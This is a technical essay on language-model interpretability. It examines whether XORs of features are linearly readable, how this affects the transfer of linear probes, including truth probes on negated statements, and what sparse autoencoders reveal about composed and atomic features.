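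A linear probe can use both s and the XOR, because it learns from the whole difference between positive and negative reviews, which contains both vectors. By the four-term formula, this difference is 2(hS + hSC) for films and 2(hS − hSC) for products. Marks began with a version of the argument that he labelled incorrect, which assumes that the probe picks either s or the XOR. Picking s would give 100% accuracy on product reviews and picking the XOR would give 0%, so one would expect 50% on average.

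A probe that points along hS + hSC therefore separates positive from negative product reviews by an amount proportional to

(hS + hSC) · (hS − hSC) = |hS|² − |hSC|².

Marks assumed that hS and hSC are equally long and at right angles. In the corrected version, the separation is then zero and every probe has 50% accuracy. The faulty version also gives 50%, but only as an average, because half of all probes would classify every example correctly and the rest would classify every example incorrectly.

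The argument applies beyond films. If every pair of readable features had an equally prominent XOR, any systematic difference between training and test data would ruin a probe. Marks pointed out that researchers instead typically see considerable transfer, which gets gradually worse as the new data become less like the training data.

### How far the direction turns

The expression |hS|² − |hSC|² already suggests a way out, since it is positive whenever the feature's own vector is longer than the interaction term. Yang and colleagues work out how much transfer to expect. They assume that hS and hSC are at right angles, and write r for the squared length of hSC divided by the squared length of hS. The cosine of the angle between the feature's directions in the two contexts is then

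cosine = (1 − r)/(1 + r).

A cosine of 1 means the direction is the same in both contexts, 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and a negative value means the direction has largely reversed. Yang and colleagues call this cosine "abstraction", a term from neuroscience, but "alignment" is a simpler name.

Alignment determines how well a probe transfers. Take a probe that points from the average negative film review to the average positive one. If its scores on product reviews follow a normal distribution around each group's average, its error rate there is about

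Φ(−cosine × separation/2σ).

Here "separation" is the distance between the average positive product review and the average negative one, σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the table, separation/2σ is 3, which would give an error of 0.13% with perfect alignment.

| Length of hSC relative to hS | Cosine | Error in the new context |
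|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.16% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 88% |

When the XOR is half as long as the feature, the probe's error rate rises more than 25-fold, but the probe is still right over 96% of the time. When the XOR is a tenth as long, the error rate barely changes. Marks's prediction of total failure corresponds to the row where the lengths are equal, but arbitrary XORs have low salience, at least in his plots.

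The same reasoning explains why transfer gets worse gradually. Real datasets differ in many ways at once. Suppose 100 features are constant in training, each has an interaction with s that is a tenth as long as hS, and all these vectors are at right angles. Flipping one of the 100 features then lowers the cosine by 0.01, flipping ten lowers it by 0.1, and flipping all of them brings it to zero. (This leaves out interactions among three or more features.)

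The formula can underestimate a probe's error because it assumes that researchers reset the threshold to the midpoint between the two groups in the new context. If they keep the old threshold, the probe can fail for a reason unrelated to XORs, because moving from films to products also shifts all the activations by −2hC. If this shift moves the scores by one σ, the error rises from 0.13% to about 1.1% even in a purely additive encoding.

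### What training and nonlinear layers do to alignment

Training can shrink an interaction that the task doesn't need. Yang and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer linear network, r in the hidden layer ends up as the geometric mean of r in the inputs and r in the training targets. If the interaction is as prominent as the feature in the inputs (r = 1) but r is only 0.01 in the targets, the hidden layer ends up with r = 0.1 and a cosine of 0.82. If the targets don't depend on the interaction, alignment becomes perfect regardless of the inputs.

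Language models are further from this ideal because, as Yang and colleagues note, next-token prediction targets can have a considerable interaction component, unlike hand-made labels. ReLU networks also depend more on their inputs. Even when the targets contain no interaction, the theory predicts perfect alignment before the ReLU only if the interaction in the inputs is no larger than the feature.

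Activation functions then reduce the alignment again. For infinitely wide layers, Yang and colleagues prove that the activation function multiplies the alignment by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers erf, an S-shaped function, and the leaky ReLU family, which includes ordinary ReLU. For a layer of random ReLU neurons that receives only s and c, at equal strength, one can calculate by hand that alignment falls from 1 to 0.47. A residual stream restores much of the alignment because it keeps the original, additive copy of the features. If the layer's weights preserve the input's length and the layer writes its output in new directions, alignment in the stream is 0.86.

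To test the theorem, Yang and colleagues replaced the activation function with a linear one, one layer at a time, and measured alignment just after that layer. They used DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. At each of the 24 layers, the cube-versus-sphere directions for the two colours became more aligned or stayed equally aligned. Yang and colleagues did not report probe accuracies for this model.

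Linear probes transferred to new word pairs in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. The features were 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, each with 80 pairs of translated words. Probes trained on 40 word pairs averaged 94.4% accuracy on the other 40. Making the final block's activation linear raised that average to 95.3%, and raised the average cosine between the difference vectors of separate word pairs from 0.207 to 0.242. After this change, 17 of the 18 probes did at least as well as before, while the French–Spanish probe fell from 85.0% to 83.8%.

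These gains are in the predicted direction, but they are small. The test also differs from Marks's scenario, in which one particular feature is constant in training and flips afterwards. Here, the probe was tested on new words. Its accuracy can be high at an alignment of only 0.2 because much of each difference vector is specific to its two words, and this part largely averages out over 40 training pairs.

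The paper's one real test with a flipped context uses recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A classifier learned to separate things with limbs from things without them, using tables and boats, and was then tested on animals and fruits. The average accuracy on this test and its reverse was 37% in area V4 and 60% in the inferior temporal cortex, which comes later in visual processing. The V4 score is below 50%, which suggests that the direction partly reversed there, as in the bottom row of the table.

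### Faint but clean directions

The calculation so far uses a probe that points from one group's average to the other's. Most researchers instead use logistic regression, which weights each direction by roughly the difference between the group averages divided by the variance within the groups, so it favours directions with little scatter.

An XOR with low salience can still hurt a probe's transfer if the noise in its direction is also low. Suppose the feature's vector, hS, has length 3, and the texts' representations scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. Suppose the XOR's vector, hSC, has length 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in its direction. The XOR's vector is a tenth as long as the feature's, but its signal-to-noise ratio is the same.

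| Probe | Error in the training context | Error in the flipped context |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| Weighted by noise | 0.001% | 50% |

The noise-weighted probe does better on data like its training data and fails completely on other data. For this probe, r in the formula is effectively the ratio of squared signal-to-noise ratios, which is 1 here. Marks's near-perfect XOR probes must have used directions, or combinations of directions, in which the XOR was large compared with the scatter. His PCA plots show only how much the activations vary, so they can't rule out this kind of failure.

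*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared difference-in-averages probes with logistic regression on LLaMA-2 models. It used a noise correction for the difference-in-averages probes on data like the training set, but left it out when testing them on new datasets. Without the correction, these probes transferred about as well as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, and less well in the 7-billion-parameter model. Noise weighting therefore did not hurt transfer in these tests in the way the example allows.

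Noise also makes it harder to compare probes by their cosines. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truth probes from different tasks had a cosine below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. It concludes that different tasks use different truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found plain cosines near zero even between probes that transferred almost perfectly, because the many dimensions that carry mostly noise largely determine the cosine.

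The cosine adjusted for the covariance of the activations explained 96% to 99.9% of the variation in transfer accuracy, compared with 1% to 55% for the plain cosine. This supports the idea that alignment governs transfer, as long as alignment is measured along directions that carry signal.

### Truth and negation

In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on statements that begin with "Alice:" worked fine on statements that begin with "Bob:", but one trained on statements without "not" worked much less well on negated statements. The XOR of truth with the name and the XOR of truth with "not" were both readable, so the readability of these XORs can't alone explain why the first probe transferred better.

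The length of the interaction term can explain why linear probes often still transfer. The XOR of has_not and label should be prominent in a model's representations because it is useful: it gives the underlying fact about the city. The XOR of has_alice and label has no evident use. Changing "Alice" to "Bob" should therefore rotate the truth direction only slightly, while adding "not" can rotate it a lot.

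Marks and Tegmark had seen this rotation in PCA plots of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, plain and negated statements about cities separated into true and false along opposite directions. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. In terms of the formula, hSC starts out longer than hS, then the two are equal in length, and finally hS is longer. Similarly, statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

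*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failure of probes on negated statements with a two-dimensional truth subspace. One direction separates true from false in the same way for all statements. The other also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements. If s is truth and c is polarity, these directions are hS and hSC. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of the two, as in Marks's argument.

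The balance between the two directions varies greatly by layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a probe on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it.

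From layer 4, the probe was nearly perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers it transferred well. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explained:

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General direction | Implied cosine |
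|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | about −0.6 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | about 0 |
| 16 | smaller | larger | positive |

The last column is a rough estimate that treats the two directions as perpendicular and the variance shares as squared lengths. With the separation used earlier, a cosine of −0.6 gives an AUROC of about 0.01, which fits the inverted probes. The two directions are equally strong at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed in models including the older LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

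Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier interpreted the failure on negation more pessimistically, arguing in a passage quoted in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that the probes had probably found a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. This is a fair description of the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on an early layer, but it fits those trained on the middle layers less well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tested this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found strong transfer across simple logical changes such as negation, and weaker transfer to harder question sets.

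Negation is the clearest case of an XOR that misleads a probe, but it is weak evidence about XORs that aren't useful to the model. The best evidence about those is still Marks's test with Alice and Bob, in which the probe transferred.

### Other features held fixed

Probe training often holds the prompt format fixed too. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two formats were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers. Adding a meaningless phrase or a request to read the sentence before the statement also rotated the directions, though less. Asking the model to judge a statement may well change what it computes, so a large interaction is unsurprising here too.

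*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found a milder effect. It trained probes to detect ungrammatical sentences using one grammatical phenomenon at a time, then tested them on others. Most transferred, but probes tested on the phenomenon they were trained on were on average 14.0% more accurate at the critical region of the sentence and 6.6% more accurate at its end. The gap was largest in small and medium-sized models. A moderate interaction between grammaticality and the phenomenon would produce this pattern, although the study did not measure one.

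Larger losses often have a more ordinary cause than XORs. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes predicted learners' language proficiency from their texts. Agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on texts from the training collections and 0.379 on texts from other collections. The paper attributes the drop to probes that relied on the language and topic of the texts, which correlated with proficiency in the training data.

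### Is this just spurious correlation?

Marks and Shah disagreed about whether XORs add a new problem. Before Marks found that XORs were linearly readable, he had mainly worried about correlations between the feature he wanted and other features. For example, China has many large cities, so he had to make sure that a probe couldn't use the word "China" as a sign that a statement was true. A feature that never varied in the training data seemed harmless, because it can't correlate with anything. But when XORs are readable, even a constant feature such as "relates to geography" can distort a probe. This seemed to mean that finding a good direction requires training data that vary in every feature the model represents.

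Shah replied that such failures could happen without XORs. He and his colleagues had described an agent trained in a simple game world where monsters were almost always present. When they tested the agent in a world without monsters, it still behaved as if it needed protection.

Marks considered this an ordinary spurious correlation. When monsters are present, picking up shields correlates with a high score, so the agent learns to value shields. He predicted that the agent would not have made this mistake if shields had been useless in training, even though monsters were always present. By contrast, a probe that learns an XOR fails without any such correlation between basic features.

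Shah saw no sharp distinction between this problem and ordinary spurious correlations. When c is constant in the training data, s and its XOR with c are perfectly correlated there, so a probe that relies on the XOR has picked up a spurious correlation. Marks accepted this description but thought that the number of XORs made the problem different in practice. He thought researchers might be able to deal with a feature such as "true according to Alice", but he did not see how they could control for arbitrary Boolean functions of all the unwanted features. In his view, they would have to hope that these directions have low salience, or come up with a new idea.

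Shah correctly describes the form of the failure, in which the two signals match in training but differ in testing. Marks is right that checking for correlations among the basic features would miss it. How much this matters depends on salience, on which they largely agreed. Shah expected arbitrary XORs to have low salience and considered the strongest form of RAX, in which salience does not vary, clearly false. Marks ended up thinking he could mostly ignore the problem, but he wasn't certain, since XORs had visibly interfered in the DeepMind experiments. He said he would feel better about CCS and other linear methods if XORs turned out not to matter for transfer in practice. Shah accepted linear probes but preferred to train them with labels.

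XORs can also make a probe look better than it is. On the film-review prompts in the original CCS work, a probe could often judge whether a claim about a review's sentiment is correct by checking whether the review contains "great" and whether the claim contains "positive". The claim is probably correct if both words appear or neither does. This shortcut is an XOR-type function of the two words and doesn't require a representation of truth. Marks thought it might explain why the original CCS experiments worked at all. A probe that uses it would presumably do worse on reviews that express approval in other words.

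### Making probes more robust

Varying the second feature in the training data addresses the problem directly, and it requires less than Marks feared. If c varies independently of s and takes both values equally often, s and sc are no longer correlated, so the XOR doesn't have to be balanced separately. When a share p of the training texts has c = +1, the difference between the averages points along hS + (2p − 1)·hSC, so an unequal mixture still removes part of the interaction term. The table shows the effect when hSC is as long as hS, the noise is equal in all directions, and separation/2σ is again 3.

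| Training texts with c = +1 | Share of hSC that the probe learns | Error where c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.7% |

Logistic regression may need fewer examples of the rarer kind, because it keeps adjusting the direction until it classifies them correctly too.

Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better when trained on both statements and their opposites. Adding negated statements to the statements about cities improved transfer, mostly to negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements also helped, even though the test sets looked very different. In the two larger models, probes trained on this combination were more than 95% accurate on the statements about Spanish words. According to Poulis and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane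 Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on a single task failed on other tasks, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

Varied training data doesn't always help a probe transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements even when the training data included both the same statements without the negation and negated statements on other subjects. Researchers also can't vary a feature they haven't thought of, or one that never varies in the texts they can collect.

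A penalty on large weights protects against a different problem, an XOR that is faint but has little noise. The penalty acts roughly like adding equal noise in every direction, so it matters most in directions that had little noise. In the earlier example, adding a variance of 0.1 in each direction lowers the noise-weighted probe's error in the flipped context from 50% to about 0.4%, while its error in the training context rises only from 0.001% to about 0.05%. This agrees with the prediction in *Compressed Computation* that penalised probes favour the feature over its XOR, because the XOR takes larger weights to read.

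A penalty on large weights cannot help when the XOR is as prominent as the feature. A very strong penalty makes the probe point from one class average to the other, and that probe still learns hS + hSC. Poulis and colleagues trained all their probes with such a penalty, but the probes in the early layers were still inverted. Choosing a later layer would have helped more. The early probes' validation scores did not reveal the inversion because they were measured only on plain statements.

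Researchers can notice such a failure only by testing the probe on data where the second feature has its other value. With labelled texts for all four cases, they can also estimate hS and hSC and calculate the alignment before relying on the probe. To estimate the risk from features that nobody has thought of, they could flip a sample of arbitrary features, such as the name before a statement or a random word after it, and see how much accuracy typically drops. Marks's test with Alice and Bob is a single example of this. No one appears to have published a test that covers many arbitrary features in a current language model and compares the drops in accuracy with the measured lengths of the interaction terms.

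## Do readable XORs mean a model has exponentially many features?

RAX is a claim about pairs of features, but in its strongest form it also applies to the XORs of those pairs. If a, b and c are readable, then a XOR b is readable, and so is (a XOR b) XOR c, which is true when an odd number of the three features are true. Every set of two or more features has one such XOR, so n features have 2^n − n − 1 of them. That is 4 for three features, 1,013 for ten, about a million for 20, and about 10^30 for 100.

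The XORs of pairs alone would be too many to list. Adler and Shavit cite a search that found about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers who ran the search thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Twelve million features have about 72 trillion pairwise XORs.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

Marks was concerned about the number of features because in many plans for using interpretability, researchers collect candidate directions, work out which one they want, and then use it. For example, to find out what a model believes, they might collect many probes that separate true from false statements in the training data, then discard those that track something else, such as what well-informed people think is true.

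Suppose 30 features are constant in the training data. If only pairwise XORs are readable, the truth direction fits the training data perfectly, and so do 30 others, each the XOR of truth with one constant feature. Under unrestricted RAX, truth can also be XORed with any subset of the 30, so about a billion directions fit perfectly.

Researchers with trustworthy labels could still find the right candidate among a billion. Each wrong candidate has a one-half chance of mislabelling a new text in which the 30 features take random values, so a few dozen such labelled texts would probably eliminate them all. But inspecting the candidates one by one would be impractical, and researchers can't rely on labels in areas where people can't tell what is true, which is where a probe for a model's beliefs would be most useful.

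Marks saw two ways to avoid concluding that models have exponentially many features. The XORs might be by-products that take up no extra capacity, or models might represent only some of them. Shah thought the second was more likely, because XORs of many features should be less useful for prediction than XORs of fewer features, and weaker when they arise by accident.

### A limit from Forster's theorem

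One reader of Marks's results asked whether any function could make every XOR of n features linearly readable. Another proved that this takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions.

The proof starts from a table with one row for each combination of feature values and one column for each XOR. An entry is −1 if the XOR is true for that combination and +1 if it is false. If linear probes can read every XOR from d activations, then d + 1 numbers per row (the activations and a constant) and d + 1 numbers per column (the probe's weights and threshold) are enough to reproduce every sign in the table. By a theorem of Forster, d + 1 must be at least the square root of the number of entries, divided by the largest factor by which the table, as a matrix, can stretch a vector. The columns are orthogonal, so that factor is the square root of the number of rows. The minimum is therefore the square root of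 the number of columns, or 2^(n/2) for n features.

A model with 5,120 dimensions, such as LLaMA-2-13B, could therefore make all XORs readable for at most 24 features. Doubling the number of dimensions would add only two. The limit holds for any computation and any arrangement of directions, because the proof uses only the positions of the points. LLaMA-2-13B surely has more than 24 readable features that vary independently, so unrestricted RAX can't be true of it.

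The same argument works for any selection of XORs. Perfect probes for C different XORs (counting single features as one-way XORs) need d + 1 to be at least √C, so the number of readable XORs can grow at most with the square of the number of dimensions. For 5,120 dimensions, the limits are:

| XORs that must be readable | Largest possible number of features |
|---|---|
| all of them | 24 |
| those of up to three features | 539 |
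| those of up to two features | about 7,200 |

The exponential limit therefore does not apply to pairwise XORs. The table gives upper limits, and the true maximum may be much lower. In 5,120 dimensions, all the XORs among at most 12 features can be read off exactly, which means recovering each XOR's value rather than just its sign.

Forster's theorem assumes that the probes make no mistakes on any combination, and 24 features have almost 17 million combinations. Real probes make some mistakes, and a dataset contains only some combinations, so an experiment could find more readable XORs than the limit allows. But errors also make XORs of many features harder to read. Suppose one reads each feature with 99% accuracy and independent errors, then combines the readings perfectly. The XOR is right 98% of the time for two features, 76% for 32 and 57% for 100.

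### Storing and computing combinations of sparse features

The limits in the table assume that features can occur in any combination, including all at once. Most features of language are absent from most texts, so storing them takes far fewer dimensions. Garg and colleagues distinguish storing features as a sum of directions from making them accessible to linear probes, though researchers often treat the two as the same. With m features in total and at most k active at once, recovering them takes about k·log(m/k) dimensions if the decoder can be nonlinear, and about k²·log m if it must be linear. The linear figure is nearly optimal, since linear decoding always needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions.

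The k² comes from interference between features. If each feature adds less than ε/k to any other feature's probe, the total error stays below ε when k features are active. Random directions overlap this little once the number of dimensions reaches roughly (k/ε)²·log m. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower limit applies to yes/no features and linear classifiers, which is the setting of Marks's probes. They also prove that adding an activation function such as ReLU to the probe does not help.

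By this formula, a longer list of features takes little extra space, but more simultaneously active features take a lot. Suppose a model has a million features, of which 20 are active in a given text. About 20 million pairwise XORs are then true, because each active feature forms a true XOR with each inactive one. If the model stored XORs as separate features, its representation would therefore no longer be sparse. Storing ANDs takes less space, since only 190 pairs of features are active together, and a probe can still derive the XORs from the ANDs.

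Even so, the number of active features would rise from 20 to 210. The construction would need about 200 times as many dimensions, almost entirely because more features are active rather than because of the half a trillion new entries. With ANDs of every size, about a million would be active in each text. A model might need fewer dimensions than the construction does, because 20 basic features determine all the active ANDs, which therefore can't occur in arbitrary patterns. But storing all combinations of rare features separately would still be extremely wasteful.

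A model also has to compute combinations before it can store them, and computing them takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit proved that computing m′ chosen pairwise ANDs takes at least about √(m′·log m′) neurons, while storing m′ features can take as few as log m′. So n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, which is 7.5 million for 10,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

The limit comes from counting the different tasks a network might have to perform. A network needs different weights for each choice of m′ pairs from a list of features, so its weights must contain enough information to specify the choice, which takes about m′·log m′ bits. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the number of neurons needed grows with the square root of the number of bits. Shi and colleagues note that this last step assumes a fixed number of layers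 and a fixed precision for each weight.

This limit applies to computing a specific set of combinations, so it doesn't rule out readable XORs as by-products. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit's limit for error-free networks is about m′ times the logarithm of (number of possible pairs)/m′. This falls to zero when the network computes every pair, because there is no choice of pairs to specify. For example, the random neurons that Hänni and colleagues studied make all ANDs available to a suitable readout, though no one chose which ones to compute. A probe could therefore read far more combinations from a model than the model could selectively compute and pass on.

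### XORs of rare features

Rarity also changes how much an XOR adds to the features a model already has. Suppose two independent features each occur in 1% of texts. Both occur in one text in 10,000, and only there does their XOR differ from their OR. A probe for OR, which an additive encoding already allows, would therefore classify the XOR correctly 99.99% of the time. (Always answering "no" would score 98%.)

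In Marks's datasets, each feature was true of half the texts, so OR and XOR differed in a quarter of them. This table shows how that fraction shrinks as features become rarer. The last column gives the share of the XOR's variance that no sum of separate contributions from the two features can explain.

| Share of texts with each feature | Texts where XOR and OR differ | Variance of XOR that requires an interaction |
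|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.2% |

Balanced datasets are right for detecting an interaction term because they contain enough examples of all four cases. But they exaggerate how often XOR and OR differ in ordinary text, where most of the 72 trillion pairwise XORs in the earlier example would almost never differ from the corresponding ORs.

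The argument is weaker for large sets of features and for features that often occur together. If ten independent features each occur in 1% of texts, their XOR differs from their OR in 0.4% of texts. For 100 such features, the two differ in 20% of texts. Some features are far from independent, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", which often occur together. If two features each occur in 1% of texts and half of their occurrences coincide, their XOR and OR differ in 0.5% of texts, 50 times as many as under independence. Combinations of features that often occur together are also the most likely to be useful to a model.

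### Irreducible features

If being readable isn't enough for a combination to count as a feature, researchers need another criterion. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose one for multidimensional features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call such a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and a code with a separate direction for each dog breed is an example of the second. A feature that can't be split this way is irreducible.

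Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and tested each group. In both models, they found that the days of the week lie in order on a circle, and so do the months. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other under any rotation, and neither switches off while the other is active. Experiments that altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes a given number of days after Monday.

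A readable XOR doesn't pass this test. An additive encoding of two independent features splits into s and c. If an interaction term turns the parallelogram into a tetrahedron, each corner can have its own entry, such as "queen" or "king", with only one active at a time. The tetrahedron is then reducible too, but into combinations rather than basic features. By this test, the XOR therefore isn't an additional feature, but the test doesn't settle whether the model has features for "royal" and "female" or for four kinds of person.

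Engels and colleagues keep the idea that activations are a sum of many sparse features, and drop only the requirement that each feature be one-dimensional.

### Composed entries in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can list combinations of features as separate entries even when the underlying data are purely additive, so the number of entries may not show how many features the model has.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features*, Anders and colleagues (2024) built a small example with two x features and two y features. Each input combined one x feature with one y feature. A toy model stored the inputs in two dimensions, with the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of the other. Sparse autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learned diagonal directions, each standing for a pair such as x2 with y1. This tendency weakened but didn't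 disappear when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature.

This happens because the training objective of a sparse autoencoder penalizes the total activity of its entries. If x2 and y1 both have strength 1, separate entries have a total activity of 2, while one diagonal entry has an activity of only √2, or about 1.41.

Readers objected that the dictionary's training had no information about which directions the experimenters considered the true ones. In the first dataset, the two strengths were always equal, so every point lay on a diagonal, and Anders agreed that the diagonals were then the real features of the data. In the second dataset, the strengths varied independently and the points filled a square evenly. Points spread this way vary equally in every direction, although one reader argued, and Anders accepted, that the diagonals were still the principal directions of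 variation. Because the variation is equal, the preference for diagonals has to come from the penalty, which averages 0.94 for diagonal entries and 1 for separate ones.

The entries a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on how many may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 correlated features, with about 11 active at a time. A sparse autoencoder with 11 active entries recovered the features exactly. With fewer, it merged features that tended to occur together, and with more, it learned other mixtures. The data contained no interactions, so a composed entry in a dictionary is not evidence that the model has an interaction term.

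The opposite problem arises when a model does have an interaction term. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can only add up its dictionary entries, so it has to give the combination its own entry. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "Starbucks". A dictionary can either have an entry for the company, with no visible connection to "star" or "coffee", or combine the entries for those two words, which would give the same representation for a text about coffee under the stars.

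PolySAE reads the entries' activities in the usual way, but its reconstruction also includes products of two and three of them. If z1 and z2 are the activities of "star" and "coffee", the reconstruction is

z1·v1 + z2·v2 + z1·z2·v12,

plus a constant and any three-way terms. The vector v12 appears only when both entries are active, so it does the job of a direction for their AND. Koromilas and colleagues tested this on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-2B. The entries became more useful for classifying texts, with an average gain of about 8% in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The strength of the learned interactions was almost unrelated to how often entries occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so they are not just a record of common pairs.

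Reconstruction error stayed about the same, so activations can be described about equally well with dedicated entries or with interactions. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't determine whether "Starbucks" is one feature or a combination of two. PolySAE also forces all pairwise interactions to share a small set of output directions, and 64 were enough to capture most of the structure it found. If this is right, the interactions that matter in ordinary text don't need a separate dimension for each pair.

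The amount of interaction also depends on the dictionary. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several layers at once. For each neuron and token, it identifies the dictionary entry that contributes most to the neuron's input. In a standard crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, this entry supplied about 30% of the total contribution on average. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the largest contribution at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, versus 10% without it.

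Entries that feed the same neuron don't necessarily interact, because the neuron may respond linearly to all of them. Still, the experiment shows that two dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well but differ in how closely their features are related. Since an XOR is "derived" only relative to some list of basic features, this makes it harder to say which features are basic.

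### Do dictionary entries add up in real models?

If features combine additively, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that are active for "yellow shovel" should include those active for "shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first confirmed that this can happen, using artificial data with 70 known features. A wide enough dictionary used almost the same entries for two features together as for the two separately.

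They then put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns and recorded which entries were active on the noun, mainly in Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google. Adding adjectives switched off entries that had been active for the noun alone. Bolik and colleagues conclude that, outside idealised settings, the entries active for a phrase aren't simply the entries for its separate words added together.

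Interaction terms would produce this result, but so would some ordinary features. The noun directly follows an article in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a feature for words directly after an article should switch off even in a purely additive encoding. To isolate interactions, one would need to compare all four combinations of, for instance, two adjectives and two nouns, while keeping the grammar the same.

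### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a more optimistic account of dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that a model's representation of any text is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M. They call the features on this list atomic, and prove that under certain conditions the list is unique.

The theorem compares the list with any other dictionary that describes every representation exactly. No such dictionary, however large, can do this with fewer than K active entries per text. A dictionary with fewer than M entries in total must use at least 2K of them for some texts. One with the same M and K must have the same entries as the list, though their order may differ.

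Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word for the absence of a pavement, when "tree" alone would have been enough. A combined word saves effort only if its parts rarely occur separately.

Two assumptions are important here. The directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. The features must also be rich, meaning every set of K features occurs together in some texts, with enough variety in their strengths. Natural language surely doesn't satisfy the second assumption literally.

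A conjunction with its own direction violates it by definition, because the AND of a and b never occurs without a and b. Suppose a model represents a, b and their AND with three separate vectors, and each feature is either on or off. One dictionary has entries for a, b and AND, and all three are active when a and b are both on. Another has entries for "only a", "only b" and "both", and at most one is active at a time. The two dictionaries have the same size and describe the same activations, but the second is sparser and has no entry for a. Peng and colleagues extend part of their theory to hierarchies in which a child feature always occurs with its parent, but each child in these hierarchies has one parent, and a conjunction has two.

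If the theory is right, larger dictionaries should recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for directions found by PCA.

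Peng and colleagues call entries that mix several atoms molecules. One entry in a dictionary of size 4,096 responded to the word "transform", to the Transformers films and to electrical transformers, which had separate entries in the largest dictionary. Features for the first letters of words went through a similar change. The table shows how often the entry for "a" was active on inputs beginning with three longer prefixes:

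| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

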